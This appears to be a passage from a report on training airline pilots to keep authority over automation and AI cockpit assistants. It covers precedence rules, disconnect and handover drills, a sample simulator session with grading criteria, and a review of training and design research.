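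Researchers have also compared pilots' expectations with their performance. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, Gillen first asked pilots how they viewed their ability to fly during a startling event, then tested 40 two-pilot crews in a simulator. This method can reveal overconfidence, but finding out whether pilots know the rule requires a written question about it.

### What a small sample can rule out

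Suppose the airline tests only 20 pilots in the simulator and none makes an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. For p = 14 percent, that is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, or one pilot in seven.

By the same calculation, the 18 faultless performances in Casner's experiment are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 percent, even for emergencies that the pilots had practised. To lower that limit to 1 percent, an airline would need to test about 300 pilots in a row without an error. It would also have to keep the scenario secret, which is difficult once the first crews can tell their colleagues about it.

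A small sample is better at showing that a problem is common than that it is rare. In Johnson and Pritchett's experiment on descent modes, 10 of 12 pilots failed to catch the error in time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 52 to 98 percent, so such failures are very unlikely to be rare among similar pilots in that situation.

### When pilots make the same mistake

If 12 pilots all make the same mistake at the same moment, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the rule, the display, their course or the test itself. It makes sense to look at each pilot's training when their mistakes all differ.

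An unclear rule should lead pilots to give different written answers. Before the changes that followed the Überlingen collision, careful pilots could have reached different conclusions about TCAS because their manuals and the international documents were inconsistent. A simple check is to give the same written question to the instructors and the people who wrote the procedure. If they disagree, the pilots' answers are poor evidence of how prepared the pilots are.

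Errors caused by a bad display are easier to blame on pilots, because pilots may know the rule and still fail. Degani and Heymann's autopilot is an extreme example. Pilots needed a certain height to apply its capture rule, but the display didn't show it. In the two-by-two table, nearly everyone who had learned the rule would appear to have a performance gap. The airline could test the display's effect by showing the missing height to half of the pilots. If their errors largely disappeared, the display was the main problem.

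Comparing groups of pilots helps to show whether an error comes from the display or the training. The display is the most likely cause if pilots from several airlines with different training make the same error on one type of aircraft. If pilots from one airline make it on several types, their training should be examined more closely.

Michalski and Drozdowski's radar data showed no significant differences in pilots' responses to advisories between aircraft types, or between aircraft registered in EASA countries and elsewhere. Of 81 climb and descend commands that lasted at least 16 seconds, pilots followed only 15 correctly by the stricter measure and responded too weakly to 45. A slow start can't easily explain this, since pilots had more than ten seconds beyond the permitted reaction time. These results suggest a cause common to different cockpits and regions, such as the way pilots practise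 advisories or a general reluctance to manoeuvre sharply with passengers on board. However, airline crews generally did better than business, cargo and military crews, so training or working conditions may still make a difference.

The test itself can also cause shared errors. In the GPS experiment, Durieux and colleagues counted students as failing if they blamed the airspeed indicator in the second or third scenario. But a real Cessna 172 measures airspeed from air pressure, which fake satellite signals don't affect. A student who saw the airspeed fall to zero and suspected the airspeed system was reasoning well about a real aircraft, though it would have been a mistake to ignore the other instruments that still worked.

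An airline that tests pilots on who is in charge in an AI-assisted cockpit may not have a correct answer to mark them against. For example, half of its pilots might think a turn begun by the assistant can continue unless the captain objects, while the other half think it needs the captain's approval. If the airline's procedure doesn't cover the case, the airline can't mark either half wrong until it writes a rule.

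## What the training should contain

Once an airline has a written rule on authority, it can build the course around the mistakes pilots make in practice, from obeying the wrong party to taking over an aircraft without knowing how it was trimmed. Each mistake needs its own exercise, because one lecture on automation won't fix them all.

### What regulators and pilots' unions ask for

The most detailed official guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), covers conventional automation. This advisory circular, which the FAA lists as active, describes one acceptable way for airlines and training centres to meet US training rules, though airlines may propose others. Its main principle is that both pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times and that each must be able to fly the aircraft by hand. The FAA warns that a policy covering only how to use the automation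 can shift this responsibility onto the machine.

The FAA circular describes the pilot flying as always "controlling" the aircraft, even with the autopilot on. This may help to keep pilots engaged, but a course on authority also needs to teach the narrower meaning of control: whose inputs are moving the aircraft. At Nagoya, the first officer was controlling the A300 in the circular's sense while two autopilots trimmed it against the first officer's inputs.

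ICAO's framework divides a pilot's work into competencies, such as communication and decision-making, and lists observable behaviours for each. Airlines use these in evidence-based training, a form of recurrent training based on operational data and graded by competency instead of by a fixed list of manoeuvres. The *Human Performance Guide* (2023), from the training company CAE, reproduces ICAO's lists for managing the flight path. Six behaviours concern automation, such as choosing a suitable mode in good time and monitoring automatic mode changes, and seven concern manual flying, such as smooth, accurate control. None of the 13 includes knowing whose command takes priority, so a pilot could score well on all of them and still obey the wrong party.

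EASA's expectations for users of AI are still general. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists training as part of a workable human role, along with responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. EASA presentation slides published by ICAO list an objective to "adapt the training to AI" and another on the risk of de-skilling. Issue 02 of the non-binding Concept Paper has a section on competence. Firmer requirements for pilots might come with the follow-up to NPA 2025-07.

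In the Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez advises training schools that Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires staff to have sufficient AI literacy. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 obliged companies that provide or use AI systems to work towards this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing that obligation with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, so an airline should check the current wording before basing a course on it.

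The AI literacy requirement in Article 4 of the EU AI Act probably matters more for rostering software than for a certified cockpit assistant, because most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft equipment. AI literacy also isn't enough by itself, since a pilot could understand neural networks very well and still not know whether a particular assistant is allowed to start a turn.

ECA and IFALPA want pilots to learn how each system works, where its limits are and how to challenge its output. They object to regulators promoting trust in AI as a "branding exercise", and argue that trust should come from transparency, certification, understanding and training. They also want training in critical thinking, intuition and making decisions under stress. Intuition is hard to grade, but an instructor can create situations in which an important cue, such as a smell of smoke, isn't on the screen.

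### The order of precedence

Pilots may wrongly believe that one ranking of authority holds for the whole flight, or that an AI system's advice has the same force as a collision avoidance command. A short table for each aircraft type can correct both beliefs. The example below is for an airliner with a hypothetical assistant at EASA's Level 2A, which acts only after a pilot accepts its proposal. The rows on the assistant are illustrative because each product would have its own rules.

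| Phase and conflict | Whose command governs? | Wrong belief to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: the assistant suggests a shortcut, but the controller has assigned a heading | The controller, until the crew obtains a new clearance or has an emergency | "The assistant must have checked the traffic." |
| Climb or descent: TCAS commands a climb and the controller says to descend | TCAS, unless obeying it would create a greater danger | "The controller can see the whole situation." |
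| Approach: the ground proximity system commands "pull up" while the assistant shows a normal approach | The ground proximity warning | "The assistant would have noticed the terrain." |
| Diversion: the assistant recommends one airport and the captain prefers another | The captain | "I need proof before I can refuse." |
| Descent: the assistant is slowing the aircraft and the pilot wants to stop it | The pilot | "It has to finish what it started." |

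Pilots could fill in a blank copy of the table before they see the airline's answers. The instructor should then explain the reason for each rule, because no table can cover every conflict. For example, a pilot who knows that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way can see why a compromise such as levelling off is dangerous.

### What changes who has authority

Authority can also pass from one party to another during a flight, and pilots may not know what causes this. Airlines already handle such transfers between people, as when a cruise relief co-pilot replaces a resting pilot on a long flight. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/002/R* (2025) amends its guidance so that these co-pilots have suitable training and airlines have procedures for transferring authority from the commander.

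The commander and the relief co-pilot can discuss a transfer of control, but an automatic system may act because of a timer, a sensor reading or a pilot's failure to respond. The course should list every trigger, what the pilots will see when it occurs, and how to cancel the change. If a system acts when nobody responds, pilots should let its countdown expire in the simulator at least once. They will probably remember watching the aircraft turn after 30 seconds better than reading that it will.

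Some pilots will miss a transfer because they were out of their seat or busy with something else. The FAA recommends briefing a returning pilot on the current modes and the state of the aircraft. In a cockpit with an AI assistant, this briefing should also cover which tasks the assistant currently has.

### The system's limits

Pilots need to know which data the system uses, which it leaves out, and how it behaves outside the conditions it was built for. In those conditions it may show a warning or stop responding, but it may also carry on normally. Pilots can easily assume that the system has considered everything relevant, or that a blank display means all is well.

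CAE describes a December 2019 incident in which the conventional autopilot of an Air France Airbus A318 approaching Toulon captured and kept following a false glideslope, a misleading copy of the radio beam that guides the descent. The nose rose to 30 degrees and the speed fell to 96 knots before the crew recovered. The autopilot was following a glideslope as designed, so knowing the mode would not have been enough. The pilots also had to notice that the aircraft's behaviour made no sense for an approach.

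The FAA calls for "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare an output with a rule of thumb. For example, a jet flying at 420 knots covers seven nautical miles a minute. If an assistant gives a flight time of 20 minutes to an airport 210 nautical miles away, something is wrong, because the flight should take about 30. When a number looks wrong, the crew should consult other sources if there is time. If time is short, the FAA suggests a simpler and more conservative choice.

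Such checks catch large errors in what the system displays, but not information it leaves out. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all the figures for Hanover could have been correct while the airport was filling up. Pilots should memorise the few important things each assistant ignores, such as traffic, and ask about them separately.

Training should also explain what any confidence level the system shows refers to. "90 percent" might mean the system is fairly sure it has identified a runway, or fairly sure the runway is the best choice. Ziakkas and colleagues want pilots to learn how confident the system is in an output, where the output's data came from, and whether it suits the situation.

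### What stays engaged after a disconnect

Pressing the disconnect button does not necessarily turn off all the automation or mean that the aircraft is in balance, although a pilot may think so.

The FAA recommends practising different combinations of automation, including one in which only the autothrottle is on. Many courses teach automation as a series of levels. CAE uses four: no automation, the flight director and autothrottle, the autopilot, and the flight management system. These levels are easy to remember, but they group the flight director with the autothrottle, although a crew can use one without the other. The FAA considers such hierarchies difficult to apply in practice.

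The ladder also encourages pilots to drop to the bottom level, flying without automation, when something unusual happens. CAE lists traffic avoidance and wind shear among the situations for doing so. For traffic avoidance, that would be the wrong habit on an Airbus whose autopilot flies collision advisories. In one FAA example, a pilot sees the guidance switch to a wind shear escape and decides not to interfere. In another, the aircraft rolls left when the pilot expected a level turn to the right, and the pilot disconnects both the autopilot and the autothrottle.

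A better lesson would cover each way to disconnect the autopilot on the pilot's aircraft type, including pushing hard on the controls. It would explain what stops, what continues and how the aircraft is trimmed afterwards. It would also cover the AI assistant, which may keep sending speeds or routes to other systems after the autopilot goes off. Pilots who change aircraft types need to repeat the lesson, because habits from one type can be wrong on another.

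### Words for taking and giving control

Poor communication can leave both pilots flying, or neither. The FAA recommends three steps for an exchange:

1. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The other pilot answers, "I have the flight controls."
3. The first pilot repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to confirm it.

In an urgent takeover, a pilot may only have time to say "I have control, going around". The FAA points out that the pilot who takes over usually adapts faster than the one who loses control, who may be startled and still working out what went wrong. Both may then concentrate on flying while nobody monitors. In the drill, the displaced pilot should therefore start calling out speed and height straight away. The FAA wants crews to practise this with the captain and first officer in either role, and also with a pilot taking over from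 automation.

These phrases were made for two people, and an AI system may not respond to them. Saying "I have speed" doesn't stop an assistant from managing the speed. The pilot has to take the task back through the controls, and the crew has to check the display, which replaces the other pilot's answer. An airline might use wording like this:

- Pilot flying: "Taking speed from the assistant."
- Pilot monitoring, after checking the display: "Assistant speed off. You have speed."

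The FAA reports that calling out every mode change works well until the workload rises, when pilots may stop doing it. Some airlines therefore require callouts only for unexpected changes and at critical times. With an AI assistant, the most important callouts are probably those made when a task passes between the assistant and a pilot.

### Challenging and refusing advice

A pilot may think they need proof that advice is wrong before refusing it, or may think a colleague has already checked it. Pilots already learn how to challenge each other. The FAA describes a progression in which the pilot monitoring points out a problem, then suggests a correction, and takes control if necessary. Under a "two-challenge rule", the pilot monitoring takes over when the other pilot fails to respond to two challenges in a row.

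Challenging an AI system is different because most systems can't take part in a discussion. The crew can still do several useful things in order:

1. Choose a preferred option before looking at the recommendation.
2. Ask what the system hasn't considered.
3. Set a time by which the captain must decide.
4. State the decision aloud and check that the system isn't still carrying out its own proposal.

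Crews need practice with both good and bad advice from the assistant. If it is wrong in every exercise, pilots will learn to reject its advice automatically. The two-challenge rule still applies between the pilots, for instance when the pilot flying follows a bad recommendation and ignores a colleague's objections.

Refusing AI advice can also be socially difficult. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) reports, based on interviews at Turkish Airlines, that people from different cultural backgrounds may interpret the same AI output differently. Some may assume it reflects what the airline wants, especially where people rarely question authority, while others may dismiss useful advice. The interviews also suggest that staff challenge AI less when it is unclear who will be held accountable for the decision. An airline could help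 by promising in writing not to punish a pilot for a reasonable refusal that turns out badly.

### Flying by hand after a takeover

A takeover continues after the pilot presses the disconnect button. The FAA recommends that scenarios involving handling problems continue to a landing. In its example of runaway trim, the crew has to take control, diagnose the fault, run the checklists, talk to the controller and land an aircraft that is still out of trim. An instructor who ends the scenario once the aircraft is steady won't learn whether the crew can complete the remaining tasks.

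The FAA suggests tasks that are less predictable than familiar exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrust or help from the controller. It also encourages hand-flying on ordinary flights when conditions allow, but advises against monthly quotas unless there is evidence for them.

Pilots also need to practise thinking without the assistant. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that heads of training fear "cognitive erosion", in which people who rely too much on AI lose the ability to think critically on their own. In one exercise, pilots could use charts and weather reports to plan a diversion with the assistant switched off. Pilots who can't do this will also struggle to judge the assistant's recommendations.

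### Proposals for training with AI

Ziakkas and colleagues recommend scenarios in which an AI system behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Pilots would practise saying they are unsure, explaining how the output differs from what they expected, and deciding how to check it. Instructors would observe and assess confusion rather than treat it as a personal failure. The debriefing would draw on Safety-II, an approach that studies how people make things go right as well as why things go wrong.

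Training scenarios could usefully include ambiguous facts. For example, an assistant might keep switching between two acceptable airports, and the instructor would grade how the crew chose between them and whether they chose in time. But a scenario should never leave it unclear who makes the decision. Otherwise, pilots will practise guessing about the rule the course is supposed to teach.

Confusion is also hard to grade, because a pilot who is confidently wrong may look calm and competent. The instructor has to set up a situation where the mistaken belief leads to a visible action, or ask the pilot about it afterwards.

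Sarikaya and colleagues link four existing competencies to behaviour with AI:

- Situation awareness would include recognising when an AI system is uncertain or its performance is drifting.
- Decision-making would include evaluating recommendations critically.
- Communication would include stating disagreement with the system clearly.
- Workload management would include balancing monitoring against manual intervention.

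These are sensible starting points, but an instructor would need more specific actions to grade. Two instructors could easily disagree about whether a pilot "critically evaluated" something, but both could hear whether the pilot asked the controller about traffic.

The Turkish Airlines case also contains little about cockpits, since the AI systems it describes help with dispatch, crew rosters, maintenance and safety analysis. Sarikaya and colleagues, two of whom work at the airline's training centre, used company documents and interviews. They don't report how many people they interviewed or any measurements of performance before and after training. Like the paper by Ziakkas and colleagues, theirs is a proposal without outcome data. The AI-specific exercises suggested in this section, including the session below, are also untested.

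### A simulator session

This session is for a captain and first officer on a twin-engine airliner with the Level 2A assistant from the precedence table. The assistant ranks airports, enters a route after a pilot accepts it, and can manage speed during the descent. It does nothing if the pilots don't answer. The numbers are illustrative, and an airline would need to adjust them for its own aircraft.

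**Briefing (30 minutes).** The instructor goes through the precedence table and asks each pilot what the assistant will do if nobody responds. The crew reviews the assistant's data sources, including a runway database updated once a day, and notes that the assistant ignores traffic. Both pilots rehearse the handover phrases, then list what stays on when the autopilot disconnects. The instructor says that the assistant may be right or wrong during the session, but doesn't say when. Half the crews should get the second and third events before the first, so that pilots can't pass on a reliable pattern to their colleagues.

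**In the first event, the assistant's advice is correct.** A passenger becomes seriously ill in cruise. The assistant recommends Airport A, 25 minutes away, which has good weather, a long runway and an ambulance waiting. The airline's home base is 40 minutes away. The crew should check the advice and take it, since flying home out of habit would keep the passenger in the air 15 minutes longer.

**In the second event, the assistant is wrong.** The instructor resets the simulator to a new flight and, playing the controller, mentions that building work has closed part of Airport C's runway. Only 1,500 metres remain, and the aircraft needs 1,900. The destination then closes when the aircraft has fuel for 70 minutes, including a 30-minute reserve. The assistant's database still has the old runway length, so it recommends C, 18 minutes away, with high confidence. Airport D is suitable and 27 minutes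 away, so the crew must leave for it within 13 minutes (70 − 30 − 27).

**In the third event, the assistant disengages partway.** On the way to D, the crew lets the assistant manage the speed. About 20 miles from the runway, at 6,000 feet above the airport, a sensor fails. The assistant and the autopilot disconnect, but the autothrottle stays on and holds the last target of 230 knots. If the pilot flying raises the nose to slow down, the autothrottle will add power and the aircraft will rise above its path. The pilot has to lower the target speed or disconnect the autothrottle. Later in the approach, the main display in front of the pilot flying goes blank, so the other pilot has to take control and land by hand.

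| Event | Observable behaviour | Competency | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each pilot names a possible airport before opening the ranking | Decision-making | They start with the recommendation and only look for objections |
| 1 | The crew checks A's weather and runway with another source | Situation awareness | They accept A unchecked, or keep checking after everything agrees |
| 1 | The captain accepts A within three minutes | Decision-making | They continue towards the home base out of habit |
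| 2 | A pilot points out the conflict over C's runway length | Communication | They heard the controller but don't make the connection |
| 2 | The captain rejects C aloud and chooses D before the deadline | Decision-making | They delay until only C is within reach |
| 2 | The pilot monitoring checks that the active route leads to D | Automated flight path management | The route to C is still active |
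| 3 | The pilot flying takes over immediately and stays on the path | Manual flight path management | They try to re-engage the assistant before flying the aircraft |
| 3 | A pilot announces that the autothrottle is still on and corrects it | Situation awareness | The pilot flying keeps pulling back as the thrust rises |
| 3 | The pilots use the handover phrases, and the displaced pilot begins monitoring | Communication | Both handle the controls, or nobody watches the speed |
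| 3 | The new pilot flying lands, or goes around if the approach is unstable | Manual flight path management | They continue an unstable approach to finish the exercise |

The instructor notes whether each behaviour happens unprompted, after a reminder from the other pilot, after a hint from the instructor, or not at all. A reminder from the other pilot should count as a success for the crew, because catching each other's mistakes is part of the job, but the instructor still records who needed it.

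A good grade requires sound reasoning as well as a correct outcome. A captain who rejects C because "these things are always wrong" has avoided a short runway by luck and may reject A for the same reason, so the session includes both events and the instructor asks about the reasoning afterwards.

**Debriefing (45 minutes).** Each pilot first writes down answers to these questions without talking to the other:

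1. Which airport did you prefer before you saw each recommendation?
2. What convinced you to accept A?
3. What would the assistant have done if neither of you had answered the recommendation to go to C?
4. What did you know about C that the assistant didn't?
5. Which systems were still on after the autopilot disconnected, and when did you realise?
6. Who had control when the display went blank, and who was monitoring?
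7. When were you unsure of something and didn't mention it?
8. What did your colleague do that helped?

The pilots then compare answers. If one thinks the aircraft would have gone to C had they said nothing, and the other thinks nothing would have changed, they disagree about who had authority, which is a problem even if they flew perfectly. A pilot who answers "nothing" to the fifth question believed the whole aircraft was under manual control when a computer was still setting the thrust.

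After this, the instructor replays the recording with the displays the crew saw, which can show whether a warning appeared late or the pilots missed it. Each crew then repeats the event it found hardest, with a different airport or failure so that it can't rely on remembering the answer.

Instructors need training as well. The FAA wants them to understand the automation and know how to assess monitoring as well as handling. Before using this session, an airline could have several instructors grade the same recording independently. If they disagree about whether the captain rejected C, the airline should rewrite the description of that behaviour before grading any pilots on it.

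## Whether training works and when the design must change

A course may not make pilots safer even if its instructors agree on every grade. Pilots may forget the training within months, or the cockpit's design may still lead them to make the same mistake however well they know the rule. Researchers have tested training in a few experiments, mostly small and with conventional automation. The most striking figure for AI, a 64 percent gain in task success, doesn't measure the effect of training.

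### Teaching pilots how the automation works

Airliners have had vertical navigation (VNAV) since the 1980s, but AIN's *Is VNAV a Pilot’s Friend or Foe?* (2024) reports that pilots can still find it "overly complex and confusing". In the early 1990s, researchers at Georgia Tech built the VNAV Tutor, a computer course on vertical navigation for pilots moving to highly automated aircraft. The course centred on a side view of the flight and taught how settings on the control panel interact with the flight management system.

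*The VNAV Tutor* (Chappell, Crowther and colleagues, 1997) reports that the course improved pilots' understanding and use of vertical navigation. *Operator Modeling in Commercial Aviation* (Govindaraj and Mitchell), the project's final report to NASA, also describes an improvement but doesn't give its size or the number of pilots who took part.

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested a similar course. They divided 27 pilots of the MD-11, a three-engine airliner, into three groups. The first had no extra training, the second took a laptop course of about two hours the night before the test, and the third took the same course and then flew with a redesigned mode display. The experimenters stopped a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next.

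| Correct answers | No training | Training | Training and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mode display will show next | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| What the aircraft is doing now | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| What the aircraft will do next | 79% | 77% | 83% |

Training alone made no statistically significant difference. Feary and colleagues write that the trained pilots had higher average scores than the untrained ones on every measure, but their figures show that the trained pilots averaged lower on the last measure. The pilots with the new display did significantly better than the untrained group on the first two measures.

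The old display showed the words "pitch" and "idle" for more than three different kinds of behaviour. If a controller keeps the aircraft high for too long, the automation then flies the descent faster than planned to get back to its path. If the planned path is too steep, the automation instead holds a lower speed until the path flattens. On the old display, only the target speed distinguished these two descents. The new display called the first "late descent" and the second "descent overspeed".

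The new display's advantage may be partly due to the test itself. Pilots using it had fewer words to choose from when predicting the next mode, and some of the answer forms used the same labels as the display. But these pilots also had much less experience on the MD-11, an average of 604 hours compared with 1,672 in the untrained group, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

Feary and colleagues conclude that pilots need both the training and the new display. Their experiment can't show this, because no group had the display without the training, and the display might have worked nearly as well alone.

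### Practising without knowing what comes next

An experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, published in 2018, produced a much larger effect. Twenty airline pilots each spent about 30 minutes practising how to respond to engine and rudder failures in a simulator that looked like a jet but handled like a light propeller aircraft. Ten practised in the usual way, with each failure announced in advance and then repeated. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing.

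All 20 then took off from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice (p = 0.002). Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

The two groups had performed about equally well on a hand-flying test and in an unrelated surprise event, so the difference probably came from the practice. During practice, the unpredictable group had been slower to identify the failures. An instructor who judged the courses by how smoothly practice went might therefore have preferred the less effective one.

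The Delft result supports varying the order and type of events in a simulator session. But the pilots took the test soon after practising, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. They also had no assistant or controller giving them conflicting instructions. Unpredictable practice might help pilots notice such a conflict, but they would still need to have learned the rule for resolving it.

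### Which skills fade

Casner, the NASA psychologist who tested 747 pilots with unfamiliar emergencies, also studied what happens to skills that automation takes over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gave 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots about five hours of simulator tests. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and flight director off.

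The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, and they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it. Without the flight management system, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the alerts that report instrument failures and made one altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the five who never checked the other altimeters all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said their airline training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures, which would fit the Delft result.

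A captain who has lost track of where the aircraft is may accept a bad route from an AI system, even if they know it is only a suggestion.

During the flights, the experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This could mean following along with the automation keeps skills fresh, but pilots who concentrate well may simply navigate better.

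Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their experiment cannot be used to set a training schedule. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, wrongly credits them with finding a 30 percent decline in cognitive skills over four months without practice. Their paper mentions four months when describing a 1971 study, and 30 percent as the share of the variation in navigation errors linked to mind-wandering.

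The mistake matters because Leonidov uses the figure to estimate how often pilots should practise, with the formula R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is skill, t is time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. A 30 percent loss in four months gives λ = 0.089 per month, so a pilot's skill would fall to Leonidov's minimum of 80 percent after two and a half months. Practising that often may be sensible, but Casner's experiment doesn't establish that interval.

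### The 64 percent figure

Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, want pilots to learn prompt engineering, or wording requests so that a language model gives useful answers. They say prompt engineering improved task success by 64 percent in single-pilot scenarios, including a low-fuel diversion, a loss of communications and turbulence. The figure comes from an earlier paper by Pechlivanis and Ziakkas in the *Journal of Air Transport Management*.

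The 64 percent improvement compares average scores of 2.8 for unstructured requests and 4.6 for structured ones. It doesn't mean that pilots completed 64 percent more tasks. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, and Pechlivanis and colleagues don't give the scale. If it ran from 1 to 5, the scores rose from 1.8 points above the minimum to 3.6, an improvement of 100 percent. The gain of 1.8 points is more informative than the percentage, though still hard to interpret without the scale.

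Pechlivanis and colleagues also compared two kinds of request, rather than pilots who had taken a course with pilots who hadn't. They don't say how many people took part or whether the participants were pilots. Structured requests may well get better answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether a course would get pilots to write them in an emergency.

The result has little bearing on whether pilots understand who is in charge. A well-worded question can get a good answer whether the assistant is only allowed to advise or is about to turn the aircraft. To test that understanding, the researchers would have to make the pilot and the assistant disagree, then see whether the pilot knew who could overrule whom.

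Better prompts may not fix a model's poor decisions. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, pilots, laypeople and a language model answered a questionnaire. In the operational scenarios, the pilots consistently chose the safest response, while the model kept choosing riskier ones whatever the prompt. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that pilots need to know when to reject a model's answer as well as how to ask for one.

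Other recent trials have tested assistants rather than training courses. Stanford University helped test the emergency assistant, which works like an advanced search function for emergency information. According to Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Tests AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload*, 24 military test pilots tried it in a Learjet. CORDIS reports that the AIR-DA researchers used eye tracking to record where pilots looked. No published trial seems to compare pilots trained to work with a cockpit AI with pilots without that training.

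### Is training a patch for poor design?

Critics of training argue that if a cockpit misleads competent pilots, the manufacturer should fix the cockpit, because training works only when pilots remember it at the right moment. Training also has to be repeated for every new pilot, while a good design change works on every flight.

Some designs may be impossible to teach properly. In *Mode Awareness in Advanced Autoflight Systems* (1995), Vakil, Hansman and colleagues examined incident reports and mode displays, interviewed pilots, and concluded that there was no consistent overall model of how the autopilot and related systems fit together. Instructors can still teach many separate rules, but pilots have to remember them all. A later analysis found 289 rules for choosing targets and modes in the MD-11's vertical guidance software alone.

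In 1996, an FAA team identified poor mode awareness as a weakness. Manufacturers then improved some displays, airlines put more emphasis on modes in training, and some airlines introduced callouts for mode changes. An FAA-sponsored working group found these measures only partly successful in its 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. The group recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback when they change in the longer term.

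This is decent evidence that training wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that training was useless, since mode confusion might have been more common without it. Some design changes were also among the measures that only partly succeeded.

The 737 MAX gives the objection more support, because Boeing changed the software only after the second accident. But before the accidents, Boeing was relying on skills it assumed pilots already had, not on training to make up for the design. Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX without a simulator session, by taking a computer course that didn't cover MCAS. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required both the new software and simulator training.

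Defenders of training reply that no interface removes the need to know who decides. At Überlingen, the crew heard and understood the command to climb. A clearer display would not have told them whether that command took priority over the controller's instruction, because that depended on an international rule, not on the state of the aircraft. Similarly, the label "speed: assistant" shows that the assistant controls the speed, but not whether the pilot may take back control.

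This reply seems right, but it justifies less training than it might appear to. Pilots have to learn that TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's. They shouldn't have to learn that pushing on the control wheel disconnects the autopilot in every mode except one, because a manufacturer can remove that exception. Designers can also show some rules of authority on the screen, for instance by adding "pilot may cancel" to the label.

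### What designers can change

Boeing's specialists didn't regard training as the only remedy. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on the company's research into mode awareness, lists four kinds of recommendation: training in knowledge of the system, training in monitoring, and recommendations on the interface and on how the system itself works.

**Fewer modes.** A pilot can't confuse two modes if the aircraft has only one of them. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares the problem to a universal remote, which may turn off the television when the user wanted to turn on the DVD player. Some people go back to separate remotes and put up with the clutter. Removing a cockpit mode involves the same trade-off, because it may add a control or give the pilot more work. An AI assistant with a fixed set of tasks would be easier to understand than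 one that redistributes tasks during the flight, but less flexible.

The mode display could make clear who has control by listing heading, height, speed and route, with "pilot", "autopilot" or "assistant" beside each. It should also show any upcoming change, such as "assistant will turn in 20 seconds". Feary and colleagues' results suggest that the wording should describe what the aircraft is doing instead of which mechanism is doing it.

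The same action should stop the automation in every mode, and the display should confirm that it has stopped. A pilot may trigger an easy override by accident, so the crew also needs a warning they can't easily miss. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing gear light when somebody probably nudged the control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades.

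### Certification rule 25.1302

Regulators already require manufacturers of large aircraft to plan for some pilot errors. Europe introduced certification specification CS 25.1302 in 2007, and the US equivalent, 14 CFR 25.1302, took effect in 2013. The rule covers equipment that the crew uses from their normal seats. The manufacturer must show that trained, qualified pilots can use it safely for its intended tasks, both alone and together with the other equipment. There are four main requirements:

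1. The cockpit must have the controls and information that the crew needs for those tasks.
2. Controls and information must be clear, accessible and usable in the time available. They must also show the effects of the crew's actions when safety depends on knowing them.
3. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" as far as it matters to the crew, and must let them intervene appropriately.
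4. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage errors that people can reasonably be expected to make with it.

A manufacturer might meet the fourth requirement by preventing an error, making it easy to notice or letting the crew reverse it. The requirement doesn't cover skill-related errors in manual flying, or malicious and reckless acts.

The rule assumes that pilots know how to use the equipment, so a manufacturer could argue that training makes a confusing mode acceptable. The third requirement limits this argument, because behaviour that is ambiguous even to a trained pilot doesn't comply.

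The third requirement could also be difficult for AI to meet, because pilots may be unable to predict what a trained network will do, even if the network doesn't change in flight. A manufacturer might meet the requirement by limiting what the assistant can do with its output. For example, pilots may not be able to predict which airport the assistant will recommend, but they could be certain that it will never turn the aircraft without their approval.

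### New requirements for AI

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, argues that rules such as 25.1302 took decades of experience to develop and that AI is moving too quickly for that approach. Computer screens in cockpits at first led to a series of accidents involving automation, which Kirwan wants to avoid repeating. Working in the EU's HAIKU project, Kirwan drew up 165 requirements in eight areas, from system design to the readiness of the organisation using the system. They go beyond a regulator's rules to cover matters such as staff wellbeing.

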